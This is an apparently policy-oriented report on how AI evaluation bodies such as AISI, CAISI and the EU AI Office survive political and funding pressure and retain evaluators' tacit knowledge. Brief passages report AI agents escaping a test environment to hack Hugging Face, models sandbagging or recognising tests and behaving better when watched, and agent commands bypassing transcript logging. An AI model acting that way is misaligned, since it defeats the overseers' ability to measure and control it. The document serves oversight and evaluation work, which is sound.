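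AISI's score for independence could also be too high. Its letter was a serious public warning, but Burnham asked for it to be published on the day he called for international rules on AI, so it helped his case. Publishing a finding that embarrassed the government, or one that a developer had asked AISI to withhold, would be stronger evidence of independence. CAISI's low score doesn't mean anybody has changed its findings. Its staff may still be giving officials frank advice in private, but nobody outside the government can check.

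## How far do the lessons about mandates apply to AI oversight bodies?

The digital units are a fairly good guide to the threats an AI oversight body faces from its own government, but a poor guide to threats from elsewhere, because they did not depend on private companies or foreign governments in the same way. A law could reduce some of these threats, but it can leave a body's funding and independence unprotected, as it has for some bodies that already have one.

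### Where the comparison weakens

Digital units dealt with departments, some of which stood to gain if a powerful unit such as GDS got weaker. An AI evaluation body mostly gets in the way of private companies, which gives other ministries less reason to dislike it. (The American centre is an exception, because other agencies want its job.)

AI developers have some reasons to support AISI. It suggests ways to improve their safeguards, and it had tested over 30 models by April 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Developers get expert testing that they can mention to customers, though they may be less supportive when the results are bad. Their support makes AISI less likely to be closed but puts its independence at greater risk.

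An evaluation body also runs nothing like GOV.UK, so departments could carry on as usual if it closed.

Access is a clearer weakness. When an agency turned 18F down, 18F could look for another client, but an AI evaluator cannot make up for one developer's refusal by testing another's models. If one of five leading developers refuses, the evaluator loses access to a fifth of the field, which may include the most capable model.

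A foreign government can cause the refusal, as the White House did in September 2026. The American restrictions that June were blunter, and took two of the most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). MLex reported that the Commons science committee concluded in July that even allies could cut Britain off from critical technologies. Neither the September refusal nor the June restrictions required a change in British politics, so protecting a body from its own ministers would not have helped.

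The effect of secrecy is harder to judge. Ministers can look at GOV.UK, but hardly anyone can see an AI evaluation body's most sensitive work, because it could help attackers or reveal developers' trade secrets. In the transcript Byrne published, the MP tells Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A body whose successes are secret is more vulnerable to cuts when money is short, because most of the people voting on its budget cannot see what it has prevented.

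Intelligence agencies do secret work too, and many have lasted for decades. In Britain, a small committee of parliamentarians can question them privately and vouch for them to the public. AISI has been slow to build that kind of relationship. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to AISI's director that the Commons business committee had asked for a meeting in July, received no confirmation until September and was then given a date when MPs would be away. The episode does not seem to have done lasting harm, since the same committee called AISI's work "invaluable" two months later.

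The last difference is how quickly the subject changes. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI model escaped their testing environment and hacked into the machine learning company Hugging Face (Rough, *AI safety*, 2026). In response, the British government announced a new capability for dealing with such incidents. In November, Burnham told MPs that public and private organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks that month than in the previous six months combined.

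New dangers give ministers new reasons to fund a body that understands them, which makes closure less likely. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the autumn budget put another £500 million into a package that covered frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. But governments can also respond to a new danger by creating a new body or giving the work to a rival, as the United States did with cyber testing in June. Compared with a digital unit, an AI body is therefore harder to dismiss as having finished its job but easier to criticise for outdated methods.

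### A law without a budget

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had a statute, but this was not enough to keep it open. Congress created it in 1972 to give its members independent advice on technology. The OTA's board had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, so cross-party support was built into its design. In its last years, the office cost a little over $20 million a year.

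Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 after promising to cut spending, including Congress's own budget. They stopped funding OTA, apart from the cost of winding it down, but left its statute in place. The office closed in September 1995. Critics had complained that its long studies often arrived too late to influence a bill, and some Republicans suspected it of a liberal bias. OTA was also easy to cut because few people outside Congress would notice the loss straight away.

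Congress closed OTA through an ordinary annual spending vote, which was enough because the office had no other funding. Congress was also the body OTA advised. AISI is in a similar position, since the government it advises sets its budget.

Because the statute that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) is still in force, Congress could revive the office by funding it, without passing a new law. House members proposed $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left it out. The Government Accountability Office, a larger body, now carries out similar assessments for Congress, so part of OTA's function has survived.

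### Two bodies that AI laws mention

The EU's AI Office has far stronger powers than AISI or CAISI. The AI Act, the EU's main law on the subject, places duties on the developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026, and it does so through the AI Office. The process can go as far as this:

1. The Commission asks a developer for documents and other information about a model.
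2. If the answers do not settle whether the developer is complying, or if the model may pose a serious risk across the EU, the AI Office can evaluate it. The Commission can demand access for this, including to source code.
3. The Commission can tell the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion.

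A developer can legally refuse AISI but could be fined for refusing the Commission. However, the Act mostly concerns models that developers place on the European market, so it gives the AI Office a weaker claim to a model the company has not yet released. AISI has no legal claim, but in practice it often sees models earlier.

The law protects these powers better than it protects the AI Office. The Commission set up the office by its own decision in January 2024, inside its digital department. The Act then defined the office as a function of the Commission and specified that references to the office mean the Commission. A future Commission could therefore divide the office among other departments without amending the Act, as long as someone still did the work. Ontario's unit was vulnerable to the same kind of reorganization.

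The AI Act requires the European Commission to build up expertise through its AI Office, but does not specify how many experts the office needs. In 2025 the Commission put the office's staff at more than 125. Their work also includes funding research and helping businesses adopt AI, so only some of them supervise the most capable models.

The office also depends on the Commission's willingness to act. The Commission negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, and it might hesitate to fine one of them during a trade dispute. It has had its full enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short a time to know whether it would.

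South Korea's law gives its institute even less security. The country opened an AI safety institute in November 2024, inside a government-funded research institute for electronics. A general AI law that took effect in January 2026 lists the institute's tasks, but it allows the science minister to run one without requiring it. A minister could therefore let the institute lapse without any law being repealed. The institute survived its first change of national president in June 2025, seven months before the law took effect, so the law explains little of that survival.

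### The House bill for CAISI

In June 2026, the House science committee advanced a bill that would give CAISI its own statute. The committee's vote was unanimous, according to Roll Call. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal year 2027 to 2032, double the centre's allocation for 2026. It would also rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

The bill would authorise spending on the centre, but Congress would still decide each year how much to provide, and that is the stage at which OTA lost its funding. The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" for everything the centre would have to do. He proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure.

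The bill also limited how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Obernolte proposed removing the limit but withdrew that amendment as well. If the limit stays, the law will make the centre harder to close but restrict the expertise it needs to be useful.

Obernolte is also working on a larger draft bill with the Democrat Lori Trahan. According to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, it would put CAISI into law and override state AI laws for three years. Overriding state laws is much more controversial than keeping CAISI. The larger bill might put the centre into law, but it could also turn an idea that nobody on the committee opposed into one side's bargaining chip.

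After committee approval, the bill still needed votes in the full House and the Senate, then the president's signature. In late October, *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) described Congress and the president as "far from consensus" on the government's role. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

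Even a statute that funded the centre generously would leave it under the president's control. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2026) argues for a new American regulator, preferably with five members and independent of the president. But Sunstein doubts that Congress can still create an independent regulator, because the Supreme Court has recently rejected almost the whole idea of independent agencies, except for the Federal Reserve. The president could publicly promise not to remove members without good cause, but nobody could enforce that promise.

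A statute would therefore not have prevented CAISI's changes of director in 2026, but it could have prevented the pause in publishing if it had required the centre to publish its findings. Such a duty would probably do more for the centre's independence than a guarantee that it will continue to exist.

Some people in Washington favour a regulator modelled on FINRA, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision and charges them fees. In July the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration could soon agree on such a body. Congress could not defund it as it defunded OTA. But developers would pay for their own inspection, a worse version of the conflict of interest that AISI already has.

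### What the Commons committee proposed

Britain has no equivalent bill. The most detailed proposal is the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. Byrne chairs the committee, which has seven Labour, two Conservative and two Liberal Democrat MPs.

The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, several of which concern AISI directly. Nobody has a legal power to demand access to a model, developers need not report incidents, and nobody can halt a release. Voluntary cooperation also does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". If AISI concluded that a model was dangerous and the developer disagreed, the developer could still release it.

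The committee wants to put access to models into law, but it wants a body separate from AISI to do the regulating. Another parliamentary committee, on human rights, had called in September for a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*).

There is a good argument for keeping testing separate from regulation. In Britain, one body investigates aircraft accidents and another regulates airlines, partly so that pilots and engineers will speak openly to the investigators. Developers might likewise show AISI their unfinished safeguards if AISI had no power to punish them for what it found.

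The separation could be hard to maintain. A regulator would need somebody to test models, and AISI has most of the government's expertise in testing. If AISI shared its results with the regulator, developers would soon treat an AISI test as the first stage of enforcement. If it did not share them, the regulator would have to hire its own specialists from the same small pool.

A milder option, which needs no new regulator, is for the government to name developers that refuse to give AISI access. The Commons science committee called for this in its last report before the 2024 election, announced in Wired-Gov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. Publicity might work on a company that is being difficult, but it would do little against one following a request from Washington.

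### Why the British government hesitates

The government itself once wanted an AI law. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. In its reply to the science committee, the government agreed that Britain needed AI legislation and promised to put AISI on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. Jackson (2025) reported in *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* that the planned bill would have made AISI an arm's-length body.

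None of this has happened. In October 2025 a peer asked whether the AI Security Institute would get binding regulatory functions. The minister described the institute's research and replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. In September 2026 the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Within weeks Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

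Burnham wants international principles to come first and hopes the G20 will agree on them in November 2027, though he accepts that governments may have to act sooner. He has set no date for a British AI bill (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further and rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He argued that acting alone could restrict Britain's access to technology developed overseas (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). An AI law was "not something any one country could pass", according to the headline of Constantin (2026), *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*.

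Reynolds has a point. Suppose Britain had required every developer to let AISI test a model for a month before releasing it in the country, and the White House then made its September request. An American developer could not have satisfied both governments on time. It would probably have obeyed its own government, released the model elsewhere and kept it out of Britain until AISI had finished testing, so British companies and hospitals would have got it late.

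It is unclear how often developers would stay away from Britain. The threat is real, since Meta withheld a new model from the EU in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation. But the leading American developers still do business in the EU, even though it can now fine them, and Britain is a smaller market but still large enough to matter. A law that accepted American test results, or allowed a release when a foreign government had caused the delay, would carry less risk of keeping developers away.

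Cooperation also works better than its critics sometimes imply. In a May 2026 debate recorded by Westminster Brief, a minister praised AISI as one of very few labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including Anthropic with Mythos. Under a legal mandate, developers might hand over only what the law required, and lawyers would decide what that was. This is a real drawback, although the September episode showed that goodwill can fail for reasons unrelated to how well AISI treats developers.

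Reynolds's objection does not apply equally to everything that a law could do.

| What a British law could do | Who has proposed it | Does the objection apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Give AISI a legal existence of its own | The government, after the 2024 election | No, because developers would have no new duties |
| Require developers to report incidents | The Commons business committee | Slightly, because reporting need not delay a release |
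| Require access to models for testing | The Commons business committee | Yes, especially before release |
| Allow somebody to halt a release | The Commons business committee | Yes |

The government has a separate objection to halting a release. In September it rejected an emergency "kill switch" because blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if people could still use it elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This objection is fair if the danger is an attack from abroad, but less convincing if it is British hospitals or power companies relying on a faulty model.

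Nobody in government seems to have explained what is wrong with the option in the first row. The promised statutory footing was meant to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers, so the government could provide it without granting any of the powers that worry Reynolds.

### The case against permanence

The best argument against even that modest law is that it might fix the wrong remit. AISI launched in 2023 with a remit to study every risk from AI, including bias, misinformation and complete loss of control. In 2025 Peter Kyle dropped bias and added a team for criminal misuse. If Parliament had written the 2023 remit into law, Kyle would have had to ask it to change the law first. People would disagree about whether that was protection or delay, depending on whether they wanted AISI to keep working on bias or move quickly to cyberattacks.

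Laws about technology can also be slow to arrive. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and its draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them later, and the Commission could not enforce them until more than five years after the proposal. In a Lords debate in June 2026, one speaker supported a short law based on principles and warned against repeating the Online Safety Act and "still talking about the legislation in seven years' time" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

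A short law would avoid much of this problem. It could require AISI to test advanced models, publish what it safely can and answer to a committee of Parliament, while leaving ministers to update the list of dangers. But a hostile minister could cut the list to almost nothing. Requiring ministers to tell Parliament about each change would at least make such cuts visible.

Some bodies should be temporary. Baird, for example, wants Congress to set up a bipartisan commission on AI, like those that followed the end of the Cold War and the attacks of 11 September 2001. A commission has a question to answer and can close once it has reported. Keeping it open would waste money and might tempt its members to look for new problems.

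Testing models is an ongoing task because developers keep releasing new ones, but the present institutes may not always be the right bodies to do it. Private testers might become good enough, or an international body might take over. A law could allow for this by expiring after five years unless renewed, which would also force legislators to review the institutes' remit.

An expiry date would make an oversight body easier to close, since an opponent would only need to let it lapse. In the earlier example of imaginary units, 60% of those without a statute and 78% of those with one lasted ten years. If the units with a statute also had to win a renewal vote halfway through, and each had a 90% chance of winning, about 70% would last. They would still do better than units without a statute if their chance of winning was above about 77%. If some of the statute's apparent benefit comes from the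 unit's supporters, this threshold would be higher.

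## What do AI evaluators know that is not written down, and how is it lost?

Even when a law keeps an evaluation body open, its evaluators can leave, taking with them knowledge that nobody has written down. The most important part is probably the judgement to tell whether a model failed a test because it lacked the ability or because something was wrong with the test. Nobody seems to have measured how fast an evaluation team loses this kind of knowledge. Older fields offer better evidence, though estimates for one famous case range from no loss to almost total loss within a year.

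### Why instructions are not enough

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi described tacit knowledge by saying that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and for a given tilt, the sharpness of the turn needed is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not keep a beginner upright.

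The sociologist Harry Collins found something similar when he studied scientists who were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser (*The TEA Set*, 1974). Written descriptions were available, but nobody had made the laser work from these alone. Everyone who succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one, and advice from a go-between who had never built one was not enough. The laboratories with good contacts may also have had better equipment or more experience, so this does not prove that contact made the difference.

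A second case is more convincing because the laboratories were trying to reproduce a single number. A sapphire crystal with a higher quality factor, or Q, vibrates for longer once set in motion. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) recounts that a Moscow team measured a very high Q, and that Western laboratories could not repeat the result until the summer of 1999, about twenty years later. They succeeded after a Glasgow group visited Moscow and a member of the Moscow team visited Glasgow. The Russians hung the crystal from a Chinese silk thread lubricated with pig grease, and the exact technique was too subtle to describe.

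Western scientists' long failure to repeat the Russian measurement led to mistrust, according to Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014). It mattered who was right because physicists were considering sapphire mirrors for gravitational-wave detectors. The Western scientists had to decide whether the Russians were wrong or knew something that was missing from their papers, and the second was hard to believe without having met the Russians.

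Collins distinguishes five reasons why knowledge may be missing from written instructions:

- The expert keeps a trick secret, or the journal has no room for it.
- There are too many details to mention, and the expert does not realise which one the learner is getting wrong.
- The expert can show the technique but cannot describe it well in words.
- The expert does something important without knowing that it matters. A visitor may pick up the habit by copying it.
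- The expert has no idea how they do it, like Polanyi's cyclist.

Much of what people call tacit knowledge could therefore be written down if somebody knew what to ask, which may be why the Nature editorial called the significance of tacit knowledge "moot". A paper could have mentioned the silk and the grease, for example, though readers would still have needed practice with them.

Trying to repeat someone else's work can also reveal missing details. Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2026), in *Replication after Collins*, observed psychologists repeating earlier experiments and found that doing so forced them to think about the role of skill and what counts as the same experiment.

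### The material that America forgot how to make

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea of tacit knowledge to nuclear weapons. They defined it as knowledge that documents and computer files cannot fully pass on, a definition quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*. They argued that if designing a bomb depends on such knowledge, a country that stopped training designers could partly "uninvent" its weapons, even if it kept every blueprint.

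The physicists who built the first atomic bomb expected the design to be easy. In an article for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recall that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too simple. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

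The United States later lost part of this knowledge by accident. It last made Fogbank, a classified material used in the W76 warhead, in the 1980s, and in 2000 it decided to resume production. This went wrong because the agency in charge, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), had kept few records of the process and almost all the staff who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left, according to the Government Accountability Office, as quoted in Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs forgot how to make parts*. Engineers at the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee tried for several years to duplicate the material and failed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*.

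Better records might not have been enough. According to Historic Mysteries, a popular history site, the original Fogbank depended on an impurity in its ingredients. Modern cleaning methods removed it, and the engineers had to discover that it was needed. If this is right, the original makers could not have warned their successors, because they did not know the impurity mattered either. A record of exactly what went into the original batches would still have given the engineers a clue.

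The plant began producing Fogbank again in 2008, eight years after the decision to restart. NNSA, which had an interest in playing down the episode, told the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation that such problems are normal when a complex material goes into production, and that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. Still, the recovery shows that an organisation can sometimes rediscover what it has lost and understand it better the second time, though few evaluation bodies could wait eight years to do so.

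### How fast do organisations forget?

Economists estimate forgetting using a learning curve, which describes how costs fall as a producer gains experience. *Learning and forgetting in the jet fighter aircraft industry* (Bongers, 2017) found that costs for two American fighter models fell by about 15% with each doubling of the number built. At that rate, if the first aircraft cost 100, the second would cost 85, the fourth 72 and the eighth 61.

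A simple learning curve counts an aircraft built ten years ago as much as one built last month. To allow for forgetting, researchers let the stock of experience shrink a little each month:

E(this month) = λ × E(last month) + q

E is the stock of experience, q is the experience gained this month, and λ is the share of the old stock that lasts from one month to the next. If λ is 1, the producer forgets nothing. Researchers choose the value of λ that best fits the producer's output or costs.

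The best-known data on how organisations lose knowledge come from the American shipyards that built more than 2,500 Liberty cargo ships to a single design during the Second World War. The labour needed for each ship fell by 55% between December 1941 and December 1944. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) introduced the idea of organisational forgetting and estimated that the yards kept about 75% of their stock of knowledge from one month to the next. At that rate, just over 3% (0.75¹²) of the original stock would remain after a year.

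Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used better records and found much less forgetting, possibly none. In the Financial Times' *How economies forget*, the economist César Hidalgo gives Thompson's range as a loss of 3% to 6% a month, which he describes as roughly 40% to 50% a year, but those monthly rates compound to between 31% and 52% a year.

Losing experience does not raise costs in proportion. The table is based on an assumed 15% fall in costs with each doubling of experience, within the 12% to 24% range that an early study found for the labour needed to build Liberty ships.

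| Share kept each month | Experience left after a year without building | Cost of the next ship compared with before | Most experience a yard working at a steady pace can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% (Argote and colleagues) | 3% | 2.2 times as high | 4 months' worth |
| 94% (high end of Thompson's range) | 48% | 19% higher | 17 months' worth |
| 97% (low end of Thompson's range) | 69% | 9% higher | 33 months' worth |
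| 100% (Thompson's "may well be zero") | 100% | The same | No limit |

The last column is 1 ÷ (1 − λ), because the stock stops growing once the yard loses as much knowledge each month as it gains. If λ is 75%, an idle year would erase what the yards had gained in three years of war, while at 97% managers might hardly notice the effect.

### Why the estimates differ

The researchers could not observe forgetting directly. They inferred it from how much better recent production predicted a yard's performance than older production did, so anything else that changed over time could look like forgetting.

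For example, a shipyard that switches to a different type of ship will slow down for a while even if its workers remember everything. Thompson used primary sources from the National Archives to account for changes in what the yards were building, and the estimated forgetting shrank.

Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found that as output per worker rose at Calship, one of the largest yards, so did equipment per worker and the chance that a ship would develop dangerous fractures. Some of the apparent learning was therefore due to more equipment and lower quality. If researchers overestimate how much a yard learned, their estimate of how much it forgot will also be unreliable.

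Researchers have had the same argument about other industries. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* found strong evidence of forgetting in a commercial aircraft maker's costs. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes research by Morris Kleiner and co-authors, who argue that such estimates are too high because they rely on overly crude models of production.

Hidalgo cites Lockheed's L-1011 airliner as a case where a team forgot faster than it learned, since the cost of each aircraft rose from $20 million in 1975 to $29 million in 1982 as the team kept changing. But American consumer prices rose by nearly 80% over those years, so unless the figures are already adjusted for inflation, the aircraft became cheaper in real terms.

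Thompson's estimates are probably closer to the truth for the shipyards, because they are based on better data and allow for more of the alternatives. The 3% figure is best treated as an extreme.

### People who leave and people who get out of practice

A company can forget because its experienced people leave or because the people who stay get out of practice. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) found that turnover caused twice as much forgetting as the decline of individual skills. The study used records of ambulance calls to injured people in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005. Researchers cannot separate the two causes using data on whole firms, but these records linked each call to individual paramedics.

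To see what this means, suppose that paramedics who stay keep 90% of the value of their past experience from one period to the next. When one leaves, the company keeps only 70% of the value of that person's experience, in its routines and in what colleagues have picked up. The company would have lost ten points anyway, and the departure costs it another twenty. (These numbers are invented to match the ratio that David and Brachet found.)

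They also show that when people leave an organisation quickly, getting out of practice matters less because nobody stays long enough to forget much. This suggests that departures are the bigger threat for a body whose specialists have two-year terms. The exact ratio may not carry over, because ambulance companies have to send whichever crew is closest, while the head of an evaluation team can give the hardest test to the most experienced person.

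Lack of practice still matters. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 53 studies in which people who had not used a skill for a year performed about 1.4 standard deviations worse than just after training. That would put the average person at about the 8th percentile of the newly trained. Mental skills that depend on accuracy lost half of what they would eventually lose within about 48 days. They faded faster than physical skills that depend on speed, but David and Brachet cite an older study that found speed more likely to fade, so the comparison is not settled. An evaluator who spends half a year drafting international standards may therefore need time to get back into testing, even without having left the oversight body.

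Shipbuilding is a poor guide to exactly how fast evaluators forget, because the yards built the same ship again and again, while evaluators face a new AI model every few weeks. Some of what evaluators forget also no longer matters, since a trick for getting better answers from a 2023 model may be useless today. Benkard's result is more relevant because the aircraft maker could apply some, but not all, of its experience to the next model of aircraft.

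Evaluation teams are also much smaller than shipyards, so an average rate of forgetting is a poor guide to what happens when one or two specialists leave.

### What an evaluator has to judge

Evaluators' published methods naturally cover the parts of the work that are easy to write down, so the rest has to be inferred from what the work involves. Much of it concerns elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do in a test. A typical round goes like this:

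1. The evaluator gives the model a task, instructions and tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code.
2. The evaluator decides how long the model may work and how many attempts it gets.
3. The model makes its attempts, and a program scores them.
4. If the score is low, the evaluator looks for the reason, changes the instructions or tools and tries again.
5. The evaluator stops when further changes no longer seem to help.

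Anyone can follow the first three steps from a manual, but the last two require judgement because evaluators never have time to try every possible change.

Suppose a model tries to break into a practice computer network twenty times and fails every time. Interpreting this result is partly a matter of arithmetic. The twenty failures are weaker evidence of safety than they look, because a model with a 14% success rate would still fail all twenty attempts in about 5% of such tests. An attacker who let that model try ten times would have a 78% chance of getting in at least once.

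The arithmetic is also valid only if the test worked. A model that scores zero might be unable to do the task, but it might also have refused, run out of time, deliberately done badly or used a tool that cut off long results. A newcomer might see the zero and report that the model cannot break into networks. An experienced evaluator might notice that the model found the right weakness in fifteen of the attempts and then got stuck at the same point each time, which suggests a faulty tool.

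A model might pass a difficult test because a file containing the answer was left in its folder, and the scoring program would count this as a success. To find such problems, somebody has to read the transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did. An AI agent may take thousands of steps in one attempt, so nobody can read everything. Other models can do much of the reading and are good at finding problems that an evaluator has described to them. They may also find new ones, but somebody still has to decide whether an odd passage matters.

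Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and a model that does may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Sometimes this suspicion appears in the model's written reasoning, where it is easy to search for, but a model may also suspect a test without writing it down. Evaluators then have to judge whether something unrealistic revealed the test, such as a fictional company whose staff had never exchanged routine emails. A checklist of known clues helps, but the next model may notice one that isn't on it.

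Finally, evaluators need contacts at AI companies. If a model refuses a task it could do last week, a contact at the developer may be able to explain within an hour that the company has added a new filter. Without that answer, the evaluator could spend days studying the filter while thinking it was the model. As with the sapphire measurements, this requires trust on both sides, since the developer's engineer has to believe that the evaluator will keep a secret and the evaluator has to believe the engineer's answer.

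| Part of the work | Can be written down | Harder to write down |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Instructions, tools, settings and everything the team tried | What to try next, and when to stop |
| Explaining a failure | Known faults and how to check for them | A sense that the model should have done better |
| Reading transcripts | Search terms, and examples with comments | Noticing a kind of problem that nobody has described |
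| Recognition of tests | Known giveaways, and remarks by the model | Whether a new test feels real |
| Contacts in companies | Names, agreements and past questions | Trust |

Much of what evaluators know is unwritten for one of Collins's first four reasons, so colleagues could learn it from better notes or by working alongside an expert. Evaluators may also avoid writing some things down because the notes could be misused. An attacker could use a detailed account of how to get dangerous abilities out of a model, and a developer could use a list of the signs that reveal a test to train a model to spot tests. Keeping this knowledge in a few people's heads makes it safer from theft but easier to lose.

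### How an evaluation team loses it

The timing of departures matters as well as their number. If one evaluator leaves every few months, those who remain can show each newcomer how they work. Several of AISI's senior specialists could reach the end of their terms close together in 2027. If most of them left then, their replacements would have fewer experienced colleagues to learn from.

Trust is especially hard to hand over because it depends on people on both sides. An evaluator who leaves can introduce a successor, but the successor still has to earn the confidence of the engineer at the company, who may also change jobs. Hiring from the companies brings in new contacts, though the dispute over Collin Burns's past at Anthropic suggests that the American government may find such hiring harder than the British government does.

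An oversight body can also get out of practice, even if it keeps all its staff, when developers stop giving it new models. AISI's interruption in September 2026 was probably too short to do much damage. A six-month ban would have left its staff practising on older models while developers changed how the new ones worked.

The loss may be hard to see from outside. When a shipyard loses know-how, its ships cost more, and when Oak Ridge could not make Fogbank, the warhead programme was late. But an evaluation team that has become worse at elicitation will tend to report lower scores, which a minister cannot tell apart from those of a safer model. A team can also make the opposite mistake, such as counting a leaked answer as a success and raising a false alarm. Developers, though, have much more reason to challenge a false alarm than a result that makes their model look harmless.

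## How can an AI evaluation body keep its knowledge when staff leave?

An evaluation body that hires specialists for two years at a time will keep losing them, so it has to pass on what they know before they leave. Code and written records can preserve much of this knowledge, such as how to run a test and what earlier teams tried. People learn judgement mostly from one another, so it lasts best when staff leave at different times and some stay permanently. Hardly anyone seems to have tested these practices on AI evaluators, and much of the evidence comes from shops and ordinary government offices.

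### Writing a test as code

In May 2024 AISI released Inspect, free software for testing AI models, which it develops with an organisation called Meridian Labs. According to the AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, the guide to the software, a test has three parts:

1. The dataset is a list of problems. Each comes with a target, which is either the right answer or guidance for whoever grades it.
2. The solver is the procedure that produces an answer. It can be a single request to the model or an agent that uses tools over many steps.
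3. The scorer compares the answer with the target. It can look for matching text or ask a model to do the grading.

One example in the guide is a hacking exercise in which the model must find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, on a practice computer. The dataset is a file of challenges. The solver lets the model run commands and submit up to three answers, and the scorer checks whether an answer contains the flag. Apart from the challenges, the test takes about twenty lines of code.

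A new employee could run this test on their first day, but they could not learn from the code why the team allowed three answers instead of thirty, or which tools it tried and dropped. The team made those choices during elicitation, and the finished solver contains only the final version. In July 2025 the AI Security Institute published a protocol for elicitation experiments, listed on its *Science of Evaluations* page. A protocol can help newcomers compare methods consistently, but someone still has to come up with methods worth comparing.

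The code does not fully determine the result either. The AI Security Institute's *Tasks* explains that whoever runs a test can replace the solver, the grader or the message limit without editing the test itself, so two people can run the same file and get different scores. Some defaults are also easy to miss. For example, when a test uses a model as the grader, Inspect by default has the model under test grade its own answers.

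Evaluators also need somewhere safe to run a model's code and a way to manage their requests to developers. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published a guide to this kind of infrastructure, including the code where it could. The institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* says that such work is "rarely documented" and that every serious team has had to start from scratch. AISI had spent two years on its own version.

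Other organisations have adopted Inspect. Apollo Research, a British evaluator, switched from its own software to Inspect after a three-month trial, and the American evaluator METR built its testing platform on Inspect. Both already employed skilled evaluators, so their experience does not show that a team of beginners could do the same.

Inspect has had more than 240 contributors, which makes it less dependent on any one employee, but it still needs maintenance. One recent fix listed by the AI Security Institute stopped agents' commands from bypassing transcript recording. If nobody finds and repairs such faults, a later team could unknowingly rely on incomplete records.

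### How much do standard procedures help?

The best-known evidence that procedures can reduce the harm from turnover comes from retail. Ton and Huckman (2008), in *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance*, used 48 months of data from a large chain's American stores to compare each store's turnover with its profit margin and customer service. They also looked at how strictly each store's managers enforced the chain's standard procedures.

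On average, stores with more turnover performed worse. The harm was pronounced in stores that tolerated deviations from procedures, but there was no measurable harm where managers enforced them. Strict managers may also have been better at training people or planning shifts, which could explain part of the difference.

This protection seems to have a limit. In a later study, *Linking turnover to organizational performance*, Wynen, Van Dooren and colleagues (2019) followed 30 divisions of one public agency. For tasks with detailed rules, performance rose with turnover up to a point and then fell. The initial rise may be because some turnover brings in better people or new ideas.

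Ton and Huckman limit their conclusion to work that depends on "the repetition of known tasks". Some AI evaluation work fits that description, such as setting up a practice network or checking that a scoring program works, but deciding whether the model or a broken tool caused a surprising failure does not. A body could reasonably write strict procedures for the repeated tasks, which would also give its experienced staff more time to teach this kind of judgment.

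### Recording what failed

Inspect saves a log of every run. According to the AI Security Institute's *Log Files*, the log includes the settings, the problems, the model's answers, the scores and any errors. If somebody corrects a score, the log keeps the old one and can record who made the change and why.

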